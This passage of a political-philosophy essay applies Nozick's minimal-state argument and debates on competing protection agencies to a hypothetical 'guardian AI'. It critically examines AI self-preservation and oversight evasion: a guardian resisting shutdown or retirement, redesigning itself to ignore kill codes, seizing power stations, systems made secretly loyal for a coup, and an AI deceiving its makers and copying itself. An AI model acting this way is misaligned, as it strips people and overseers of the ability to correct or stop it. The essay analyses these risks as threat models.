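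Leaders' deaths also repeatedly reopened the contest. The lord of northern Iceland, Kolbeinn Arnórsson, died in 1245, and his successor lost the region and was killed in battle the next year. In 1256 the king planned to rely again on Þórðr Sighvatsson, who had once nearly pacified the country for him, but Þórðr died before he could sail home. An AI would not die of old age, so a lead it gained might last. Its makers could still replace it or change its instructions, and people might fight over who could do so.

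Distance probably also mattered. A gang in Medellín is strong on its own streets but weak across the city, which is why so many gangs survive. If an AI could use force equally well everywhere, such borders would be less likely to form, and Nozick's other two outcomes, in which one agency wins everywhere or all accept a common judge, would become more likely. This is an inference from why local monopolies stay local, because nobody has observed an enforcer whose strength didn't fade with distance.

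The Congo studies seem to support a permanent guardian only if it depends on what people produce. If armed groups plunder when they expect to lose their hold, a guardian of that kind that expects to rule forever should have the least reason to plunder. On Olson's account, the stationary bandit restrains himself because he lives on what the villagers will produce next year. An AI that needed nothing from people would lose nothing if they became poor, so it would treat them well only if its goals or its makers' instructions led it to. Owners who used an AI to collect taxes would be in a position more like the bandit's, but they couldn't expect to rule forever, because they would die even if the AI kept running.

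Medellín's gangs govern partly because residents could inform on them to the police, a stronger power. An AI that had overpowered every government would not have this reason to serve residents, because there would be no police for them to call.

The English associations are the best precedent for several AI agencies that remain separate and peaceful. They could stay small because a court settled their quarrels and none of them could defy it. AI agencies would also need a court that none of them could defy. If that court had to impose its judgments by force, whoever ran it would need something stronger than all the agencies together, which would come close to being a guardian AI itself.

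## What protects clients when they cannot leave

An English farmer who thought his prosecution association was wasting his subscription could stop paying it. Anarcho-capitalists expect the same choice to keep protective agencies honest. If an agency on the island raises its prices or sends guards who bully people, clients move to a rival, and the owners learn from their falling income that something is wrong, even if nobody complains.

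The economist Albert Hirschman called this exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) and contrasted it with voice, which is any attempt to improve an organization from within, such as complaining or voting. The option of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more to someone who might leave, but it can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. He thought the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks, and that losing their business put little pressure on the railways because the government covered the losses.

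Leaving therefore puts pressure on an organization only if it needs the leavers' money. Clients also need a better alternative, and economists disagree about whether clients of protective agencies would have one.

### Whether rival agencies would gang up

According to *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009), Rothbard thought competition would lead protection agencies to make one another respect people's rights. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that the agencies could agree to stop competing, because they need one another to do their work. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen, like Mack, expects clients to prefer agencies in a network with agreed judges. He adds that the network must be able to cut off an agency that shelters criminals.

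Cowen thinks a network of protection agencies that can cut off outlaws could also cut off a newcomer that charges less, then divide the territory among its members and tax it. "If punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly," he wrote in 1992. Cowen and Sutter argued more generally in *The Costs of Cooperation* (1999) that the conditions that help people provide public goods also help them run cartels and practise racial discrimination.

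Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, replied that Cowen had overlooked the difference between agreements that enforce themselves and agreements that don't. Suppose the harbour and hill agencies are each deciding whether to accept a common judge. The first number in each cell is the harbour agency's yearly profit in thousands of dollars, and the second is the hill agency's.

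| | Hill accepts the judge | Hill refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour accepts the judge | 10, 10 | 2, 6 |
| Harbour refuses | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

If the hill agency accepts, the harbour agency makes 10 by accepting and 6 by refusing. The same is true for the hill agency if the harbour agency accepts, so each accepts as long as it expects the other to. Economists call this a coordination problem, and once both agencies accept, nobody has to police the agreement.

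Now suppose both agencies use the judge and their owners secretly agree to charge a high price.

| | Hill keeps the high price | Hill undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour keeps the high price | 15, 15 | 5, 20 |
| Harbour undercuts | 20, 5 | 10, 10 |

Each agency makes 5 more by undercutting, whatever the other does. Both therefore undercut and make 10 each, although they would have made 15 each by keeping their word. This is a prisoner's dilemma that benefits the clients.

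The agencies might try to punish an undercutter by refusing to share the judge with it. *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (Caplan, 1993) explains why this is harder than punishing an outlaw. An outlaw agency refuses the judge anyway, so in the first table the harbour agency does better by refusing to deal with it (4 instead of 2). An undercutter still accepts the judge, so boycotting it would cut the harbour agency's profit from 10 to 6. The whole industry would benefit from the higher prices, so each agency would rather leave the boycott to the others.

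Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that fixing prices takes more organization than sharing a judge, but think sharing a judge is much harder than Caplan and Stringham assume. When a harbour client accuses a hill client of theft, each agency would most like the other to give way. Both do worst if neither gives way, so one probably will, but it may not be the one defending the thief. An agency that keeps giving way also loses clients.

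If agencies let a judge decide which of them should give way, they need rules about who belongs to the network, who may judge, and how to expel a member that ignores a verdict. Once they have these rules, they can also vote not to share judges with a newcomer, which would then have to fight or give in whenever one of its clients had a dispute.

Caplan's argument suggests that some member of the network would defect and make a deal with the newcomer. Cowen and Sutter reply that the network could expel that member, or stop hiring any judge who heard the newcomer's cases, and that judges are easier to watch than prices. The member might also not want a deal, since its clients could leave for a tougher agency.

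Both sides have examples. Caplan and Stringham describe Visa and MasterCard, which were then non-profit associations with thousands of member firms. Banks in the same network still competed for cardholders, though Caplan had conceded in 1993 that antitrust laws might explain this. Cowen and Sutter describe the NCAA, which runs American college sports. Colleges set it up in the early 1900s to make football less violent, and in 1952 it began punishing colleges that paid their players. No rival association ever broke this cartel, but antitrust lawsuits have since loosened it.

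Caplan also argued that agencies would form only a weak network, because most crime is local, disputes between agencies are fairly rare, and an agency that lost its access to judges could still patrol streets and guard buildings. Cowen replied that several local networks would amount to several small governments. He thinks the number of police forces matters less than the number of bodies whose decisions are final.

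Cowen and Sutter seem to be right about newcomers, and Caplan and Stringham about prices. A client could then leave an expensive or rude agency for another member of the network, but she couldn't escape anything the members had agreed to do together. Cowen and Sutter's example is an agency that lets its clients use drugs. If a two-thirds vote were enough to expel a member, the others could threaten to expel the agency unless it adopted their ban. The client's position would be a little like that of the Icelandic farmers who kept the right to switch chieftains after one lord had taken every chieftaincy in their region.

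*Law as a Regulated Private Good* (Hanson 2000) proposes private law under antitrust rules. But whoever enforced those rules would have to be strong enough to break up the agencies providing it, and nobody could leave that enforcer for another.

### A protector that needs nothing from its subjects

A guardian AI with its own income and machines would depend on its customers even less than Nigeria's railways did. If a whole country somehow left its protection, the guardian would lose nothing it relied on.

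People could still complain, but complaints tend to work because somebody needs the people complaining. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need has done much to keep states responsive, perhaps more than elections have. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and many paid for schools and extended political rights to get a skilled workforce and a motivated army. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police. The paper contrasts states that need their citizens with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore them.

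This broad historical argument has exceptions. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one, so good institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still taxes wages and recruits its police and soldiers from its own people, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need people's taxes or service.

Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If a government badly mistreats the families its forces come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it started.

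An AI can refuse orders too, if its makers build it to, but copies of one system would mostly obey or refuse together. Suppose an unjust order needs 50 guards to carry it out, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 obey is about 8 percent. If the guards are instead 50 copies of an AI that all make the same choice, with a 5 percent chance of refusing, it is 95 percent. Human guards influence one another, so the real gap would be smaller, but an official planning something terrible today can't be sure who will go along.

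A guardian AI could also make ordinary governments less dependent on their people. If the guardian defends a government's borders, the government no longer needs an army drawn from the whole population, so it has one less reason to keep people content. One reader of the night-watchman post expected peace to help instead, because states under less pressure to compete economically would have less reason to replace people with machines. Kulveit and colleagues do list competition between states among the reasons governments will adopt AI, but they also list its efficiency and the control it gives rulers, and those reasons would remain in peacetime.

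J. Patrick Gunning, an economist whose work Powell and Stringham survey, imagined a pygmy and a giant who can't make contracts with each other because nothing stops either from cheating. A super-giant could solve this by enforcing their contracts. But if the super-giant then breaks its own promise, the pygmy again has no protection against a stronger party, and now the giant has none either.

### Substitutes for leaving

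Nobody could leave a guardian AI, so its proponents rely on other safeguards. Most of these would work if the guardian cooperated, but the harder test is whether anyone could use them if it refused.

The night-watchman post would have the guardian resist any attempt to change its duties or shut it down without a consensus of the major powers. Ordinary people could use this safeguard only by persuading all of those governments. If there were five, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of agreeing that the guardian had gone wrong, all five would agree only about a third of the time. A guardian that wanted to stay in power would need to please just one. It might also be unclear which governments counted, because the post deliberately avoids naming any, and armies would no longer show who was powerful.

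If a procedure is too easy to use, Forethought warns, rogue actors could use it to change the rules. But even an ideal procedure protects people only against mistakes in the specification. A guardian that faithfully followed a bad specification would also follow its clause on retirement, but one that had stopped following its specification could ignore even a unanimous vote to retire it.

If the United States and China each had a guardian, people wronged by one could appeal to the other. This safeguard is backed by force, but Cowen's objection applies, because two guardians that can cooperate to keep the peace can also agree to overlook each other's abuses. Caplan and Stringham's answer is much weaker here than for protective agencies. A price agreement between agencies breaks down because an agency that undercuts the others wins their clients. A guardian doesn't need clients, so it has no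 such reason to break an agreement. Hostility between the two governments might give it a reason, but would also make a war between the guardians more likely.

A reader of the post suggested giving several guardians separate territories and letting people move freely between them. This would again let people leave a guardian if they could afford to move. It would help those who stayed only if the guardians had some reason to want residents. The guardians' makers could provide one by tying each guardian's electricity supply to its number of residents, though the other guardians would have to stop it from taking more. Every territory would also need the same rules on engineered viruses, because a virus released in the laxest one would spread to the rest, so people could not escape those rules by moving.

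The guardian's makers could also divide the work among separate systems. In one version, different systems deal with biological weapons, unsafe AI and negotiations between countries. The system that stopped unsafe AI would be the most dangerous, because it could prevent anyone from building its replacement.

If one system decides, another checks and a third acts, the checking system can withhold approval, but this works only as long as the acting system obeys the refusal. If the acting system controls the weapons and starts ignoring refusals, the other two can't force it to comply. It would be safer to build weapons that don't work without a signal from the checking system.

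Another reader thought a division like this would be necessary because training tends to give an AI values beyond its assigned task, so no single system would be politically neutral. That is also a reason to train the parts separately, since otherwise they may all share the same bias. Even then, people outside the guardian would hold none of the keys. The post compares this arrangement to the three branches of the US government, but people staff all three branches, and American voters choose the president and Congress.

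Under a fixed term, the guardian could lapse unless all five powers agreed to renew it, so any one of them could end it by refusing, whereas retirement by consensus keeps the guardian in place unless all five want to end it.

Forethought argues that most lives may be lived after the galaxies have drifted out of contact and the guardians have switched themselves off, so only a small share of people would live under surveillance. But the drift would take billions of years, and a time limit that long would not help anyone living under a bad guardian before then. To protect them, the limit would have to be much shorter than a lifetime, so even Goertzel's 200 years is too long.

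An unwilling guardian could also ignore the date. To prevent this, its makers might build it from parts that wear out or make it depend on a code that only people know. But the night-watchman post proposes that the guardian keep improving itself, and a system that can redesign itself can probably replace its parts and remove the need for the code.

A more direct remedy would be to make the guardian depend on people again. It could run on electricity supplied by ten countries, instead of earning its own money, and need supplies from at least six of them to keep working. Any five could shut it down by cutting off their supply. A year's reserve would prevent an aggressor from disarming it overnight but still let the rest of the world shut it down within a year.

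But a guardian with overwhelming power could seize the power stations during that year. The remedy works only if people could defend the stations against the guardian, and then the guardian's power wouldn't be overwhelming. Its makers would have to choose between a guardian that can stop anyone and one whose electricity people could still cut off.

### Whether Nozick's state is better placed

Nozick's minimal state has no rival in its territory either. A client who is unhappy with it can quit, but it will still stop her from punishing its clients by methods it distrusts. She also has no right to vote on how it runs. Nozick later argues that being affected by a decision doesn't entitle someone to a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice deeply affects all of them, but they have no right to put it to a vote among the five. By the same reasoning, clients are customers of the protection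 agency, and its owners may run it as they like within the limits of everyone's rights.

The agency's clients formally have less voice than the citizens of an ordinary democracy, but the agency still depends on their fees. If all 950 clients paid the same fee and 300 quit after a scandal, it would lose almost a third of its income. Those who quit might not find equally good protection elsewhere, but the owners could afford fewer guards and would have more angry neighbours to worry about. The guards come from the island and may refuse to use force against their relatives. Hirschman's account of the railways even suggests an advantage in having no rival, because the clients who complain loudest can't switch to another agency and leave the rest with bad service.

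The clients' protection against the agency depends on its need for fees and guards, which Nozick's argument doesn't require. If the owners replaced the guards with machines and lived on other income, the agency could become as indifferent to its clients as a guardian AI that needed nothing from them. By Nozick's standards it would still be legitimate, as long as it violated nobody's rights. Its clients could sail to another island with a different agency, if one would take them in, but people under a guardian AI that covered the whole Earth would have nowhere else to go.

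## Whether dominance gained suddenly can be justly gained

People who can't leave a guardian AI have more reason to ask how it came to power. On Nozick's argument, the AI's legitimacy depends on that history, because his protection agency may hold back the woman with the missing boat only if every step of the agency's rise was permissible.

Nozick sets no minimum time for that rise. An agency that signed up 950 islanders in one week would be as legitimate as one that took 50 years. But an agency with an AI might become dominant without signing up more clients. Suppose the harbour agency has 40 clients when it switches on an AI that makes its guards unbeatable. It could then enforce its judgments on the other 960 residents, who never hired it.

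Nozick would not call this agency a state, since he requires almost everyone to be a client. It would also struggle to pay the compensation it owed. If it had to contribute $40 a year towards protecting each independent, 950 clients could cover 50 independents for about $2 each. Forty clients would have to pay $960 each to cover 960 independents, though their own policies cost only $100 each. Most would quit, and the agency would need some other income to keep its ban within Nozick's rules.

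### What people may do on the way to a state

Nozick argues that people may stop one another's unreliable punishments in self-defence, then asks whether this right would permit too much. A rival that outgrew the dominant agency would endanger the dominant agency's clients, so perhaps the agency could forbid them to switch to the rival. An independent who foresaw that one agency would become dominant could perhaps forbid her neighbours to join any agency.

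He first works out what two people would do if morality didn't restrain them. Each can join an agency and try to stop the other from joining one, or stay out. He uses numbers only to rank the outcomes by each person's preferences, and the 7 is his example of how good it might be if both stayed out.

| | Second joins and tries to stop the first | Second stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First joins and tries to stop the second | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
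| First stays out | 0, 10 | 7, 7 |

Each does better by joining, whatever the other does, so both join and get 5 each when they could have had 7. Nozick points out that the state, which people often defend as the cure for such dilemmas, would here be the unfortunate result of one. Nobody could prevent this by force, because anyone strong enough to keep everybody out of agencies would first have to combine with others, which is what they want to prevent. A government that built a guardian AI to stop anyone from building a dominant AI would have the same problem.

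Nozick uses the case of war to work out what morality forbids. On the usual view, a country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, or has announced that it will attack once its army is ready, but not merely because the neighbour is growing stronger and might attack some day.

Nozick gives two cases in which the odds are equal but you may strike first in only one, so the difference is not only how likely the attack is. In the first, there is a 20 percent chance that a growing neighbour will invade within ten years, and you may not attack it for that. In the second, the neighbour's scientists have built a "superdevice" that has a 20 percent chance of conquering you and will otherwise do nothing. The neighbour is committed to using it within a week, and the countdown has started. This time you may attack, or threaten to unless the neighbour dismantles the device.

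The test, as with preventive restraint, is whether anyone still has to decide to do wrong. The growing neighbour still has to make that decision, but the one with the countdown running doesn't. Nozick concludes that people may forbid wrong acts, dangerous acts that could cause harm without a further wrong decision, and acts planned as a step towards a wrong. They may not forbid an act that is harmless in itself just because it makes a later wrong easier. So the harbour agency may stop a reckless trial, but it may not stop islanders from joining the hill agency.

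The harbour agency could complain that by the time the hill agency does something wrong, nobody will be strong enough to stop it. Nozick thinks others may still have to let the hill agency grow, even though this leaves them weaker, if it has good reasons to grow and hasn't committed itself to any wrong.

By the same reasoning, people may join forces even when they know that a state will result. Nozick imagines anarchists who fear the state as a "Frankenstein monster" and agree to stay out of every agency. He doubts they would hold out, because each gains by joining and no single person's decision changes the outcome. They are free to try, but they may not stop anyone else from joining.

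### How much warning people would have

Under Nozick's rule, people must wait until someone chooses to do wrong. That was reasonable in Iceland, where power took centuries to concentrate. It would be much less reasonable if an AI developer could go from slightly ahead to unbeatable in a few months.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loop that might produce sudden dominance. Developers look for algorithms that reach a given level of ability with less computing. Better AI systems help them find such algorithms, but the remaining improvements usually get harder to find. Suppose algorithms become 1 percent more efficient and nobody adds researchers or chips. In the model, progress then speeds up by itself if the pace of discovery rises by more than 1 percent, and gradually slows if it rises by less.

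A gain in algorithmic efficiency affects the pace of further discovery in two ways. It makes new discoveries easier or harder to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, which speeds up the search. Suppose a 1 percent gain directly raises the pace by 0.2 percent. It also makes AI systems 0.5 percent more capable, and each 1 percent of capability raises the pace by 1.2 percent. The total effect is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8 percent, which is less than the 1 percent gain, so progress slows in percentage terms. If AI systems became more useful to researchers and the 1.2 rose to 1.8, the total would be 1.1 percent and progress would accelerate.

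To compare the model with real systems, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate, based on how much companies say AI helps their engineers, is about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising. Even above 15 percent, a shortage of chips, data or human judgment could end the acceleration early. The gains might also be mostly confined to AI research, whereas dominating other countries requires skill at things like weapons design and hacking.

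In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists write that the evidence for these limits isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic says that AI systems can't yet design their own successors without people, but that this ability could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Outsiders might not notice in time that one developer is about to leave the others behind. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics, which is above one when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development and below one when it leads to a smaller one. The number can pass one before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be fast while the number is below one. So neither a calm period nor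 a burst of new models would reliably show whether a developer was about to pull ahead.

A lead also has to last to make anyone dominant. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage", because AI systems will help to build smarter ones. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue similarly in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, so an enormous gap could go unseen once AI does the research. But three companies had topped a leading test of scientific knowledge by April 2025, which suggests that the lead had been changing hands.

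If a lead could become permanent this quickly, people who waited for the leader to do wrong might act too late. Nozick leaves them two options, which are to stop a dangerous training run or to refuse to trade. They may stop a run if its makers can't predict what the system will do, because it would then be like the superdevice. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have essential parts of the chip supply chain. Their firms could refuse to sell to a leader that wouldn't let inspectors in, and this would violate nobody's rights. A boycott would work only while the leader still needed new chips.

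### Winning clients

A firm that sold AI guards to willing clients would most closely resemble Nozick's protective agency. It could buy more chips than its rivals without wronging anyone. Forethought says that advanced AI has many features of a natural monopoly, because a system costs a lot to build but little to supply to each additional customer. One firm might therefore end up with nearly all the clients through honest trade.

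The first wrong would probably come when the firm protected its lead, by sabotaging a rival's project or persuading a government to ban honest competitors. It could also come earlier and in secret. Forethought describes how a chief executive could replace his staff with AI systems, tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and have each generation pass that loyalty on. Clients who bought such guards would be victims of fraud, so their contracts would give the firm no right to the power it had gained, even if the guards had never harmed anyone.

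A company or country could also grow dominant without clients. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and Forethought warns that whoever first claimed the solar system's unowned resources could outgrow everyone else without fighting. Locke allowed people to take unowned things if they left "enough, and as good" for others. By his standard, the company or country would first do wrong when it claimed so much that latecomers could get nothing comparable.

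### Signing a treaty

Rothbard would say that the first wrong occurs before anyone signs the treaty, when governments tax people to pay for the guardian. People who accept existing states can place the first wrong later. On this view, governments may pool their forces, just as neighbours may join a protection agency, even if they know that the result will dominate the world. The treaty first violates a right when the guardian stops an outsider from doing something that endangers nobody, such as when it forbids Brazil to train a system that inspectors have found safe. If the guardian only stopped invasions and plagues, it might never violate Brazil's rights in this way, though most people living under the treaty would still not have consented to it.

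### Using a sudden lead

By Nozick's rule, a laboratory or government that races ahead does nothing wrong merely by getting stronger. But a government may violate rights at home on the way. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took control of all development of human-level AI. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct scarce supplies. By taking most of the computing power, it could in effect ban large training runs elsewhere. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this. If it did, American companies would be wronged first, long before the project confronted another country.

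A private laboratory would do its first wrong when it disarmed someone who hadn't attacked. Calling this pre-emption would be hard to justify, because a country that keeps missiles as a deterrent still has to decide to fire them. The rule against using force on those who haven't attacked protected the laboratory while it was growing stronger, and it also protects the countries the laboratory wants to disarm. The laboratory would have a much better case for disabling a missile system that would launch automatically on a false alarm, because that system could do harm without any further decision.

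Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the leaders of a government project should plan from the start how to use an overwhelming lead without violence, without provoking retaliation, and without taking away their adversaries' sovereignty. She says this may prove impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

The lead could also threaten the leader's own country. According to Forethought, coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, but mature democracies rarely have them because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions. AI-controlled forces could remove that safeguard. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a US government project fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the president later escalates a foreign conflict, the project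 head surrounds the White House with combat robots and declares himself head of state. He might well think of himself as a guardian, but he first did wrong when he made the systems secretly loyal to him, months or years before the coup.

### An AI that takes power itself

If an AI can do wrong, its first wrong would probably come well before it faced an army, when it deceived its makers or broke into computers to copy itself. If it isn't the kind of thing that can do wrong, its makers are responsible. By switching on a system that might seize power without another human decision, they imposed a serious risk on everyone else, and others could rightly have stopped them. Careful testing would make them less to blame, but it would not give the AI a right to the power it took.

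One route can also lead to another. Forethought suggests that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims, then rule for a while until the systems took power from him.

### Whether a wrongful start can be cured

People who had seized power with a guardian AI might say that someone would have built one anyway. On the strong reading of Nozick, a state is justified now if it would have arisen without any wrongdoing. An American laboratory therefore cannot justify its seizure of power by saying that China would otherwise have seized it, because that seizure would also have been wrongful. The laboratory would have to show that a guardian would have arisen in a world where nobody violated anyone's rights. That world would have no invasions or terrorist plagues to stop, but there could still be accidents with viruses and AI systems, so people might want a guardian,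 though a more limited one.

Even a successful argument of this kind would show only that some guardian is justified. The laboratory, like Nozick's restaurant, would not be entitled to be chosen. If two developers were only weeks apart, luck might have decided which was first.

A second possible cure is to correct the wrong, as a thief does by returning a stolen car. If the harbour agency used its AI to take weapons from the other 960 islanders, it should give them back, pay for any harm, and let each islander decide whether to hire it, since payment alone wouldn't show that they had agreed to be guarded.

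On the island this might take a week. A guardian AI that had disarmed every government could not return the weapons without giving up some of its dominance, and handing back nuclear missiles might be dangerous for everyone. The governments might accept something else, such as a share of control over the guardian. But Forethought points out that if a project with a superintelligent AI gave power back to the rest of the world, that would still be the project's own decision. The victims would need an independent court to decide what they were owed, but they could not force the guardian to obey it.

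People might also come to accept a guardian that began wrongly. Hume thought that nations eventually regard usurpers as their lawful rulers. Nozick warns in a footnote that it is hard to explain legitimacy by what subjects believe without being circular, since the belief in question is that their government is legitimate. Rothbard argues in his essay for Mises Daily that even a flawless origin would not by itself justify a state today, because people can sign away their property but not their wills or their rights, and still less those of their descendants.

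Rothbard's argument rules out permanent acceptance but allows acceptance that people keep renewing. A woman who freely accepts the guardian today could give it authority over her from now on, for as long as she continues to accept it. Her acceptance would not excuse what the guardian did before, or bind a neighbour who refuses.

Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorize them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution expires after 19 years. It also points to Intelsat, the multinational body that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat's founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. A wrongly founded guardian could gradually earn a better claim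 to its power through a similar process, but only if it would actually stop when people said no.

### Waiting for a clean start

Rothbard holds that no existing state passes Nozick's test. He concludes in the Mises Daily essay that Nozick should call for abolishing all existing states and then wait to see whether his invisible hand produces a minimal one. By this standard, a guardian AI could be legitimate only if it grew out of a society without states.

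The usual reply is that someone worse will take power in the meantime. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it essential to stop autocratic states from using powerful AI to dominate the world, although she wants the US to stay ready to abandon the race if it can't build such systems safely. The same worry is a strong objection to Rothbard's programme, because countries would not all abolish their governments at once, and those that went first would be defenceless against those that waited.

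The reply is weaker as a defence of seizing power, because every competitor can use it. Nozick notes that each person can be surer of his own good intentions than of anyone else's, but he wonders, following Lord Acton, whether anyone can be sure how he would behave once dominant. If fear of a worse ruler entitled the United States to disarm China, the same fear would entitle China to disarm the United States, and both would be back in the trap shown in the table.

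Fear of a worse ruler does justify stopping an attack or a superdevice, and keeping the means to resist such a ruler. It also gives the US and China a reason to slow down together. Forethought argues that leaders in both countries would probably dislike very rapid change, and that neither country could cheat for long without the other finding out. The US could promise to build only a limited amount of new power generation each year and invite China to match it. The leading country could also promise to share the benefits. Forethought says that a guaranteed 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie. The expected share is the same, but sharing removes the risk of ending up with nothing.

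A government that seized power could argue that it had no time to negotiate. That would have been hard to show in September 2026, because Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI research was well below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. They also think the feedback is getting stronger, so the excuse may become more believable. Governments would do better to negotiate while the feedback is still weak.
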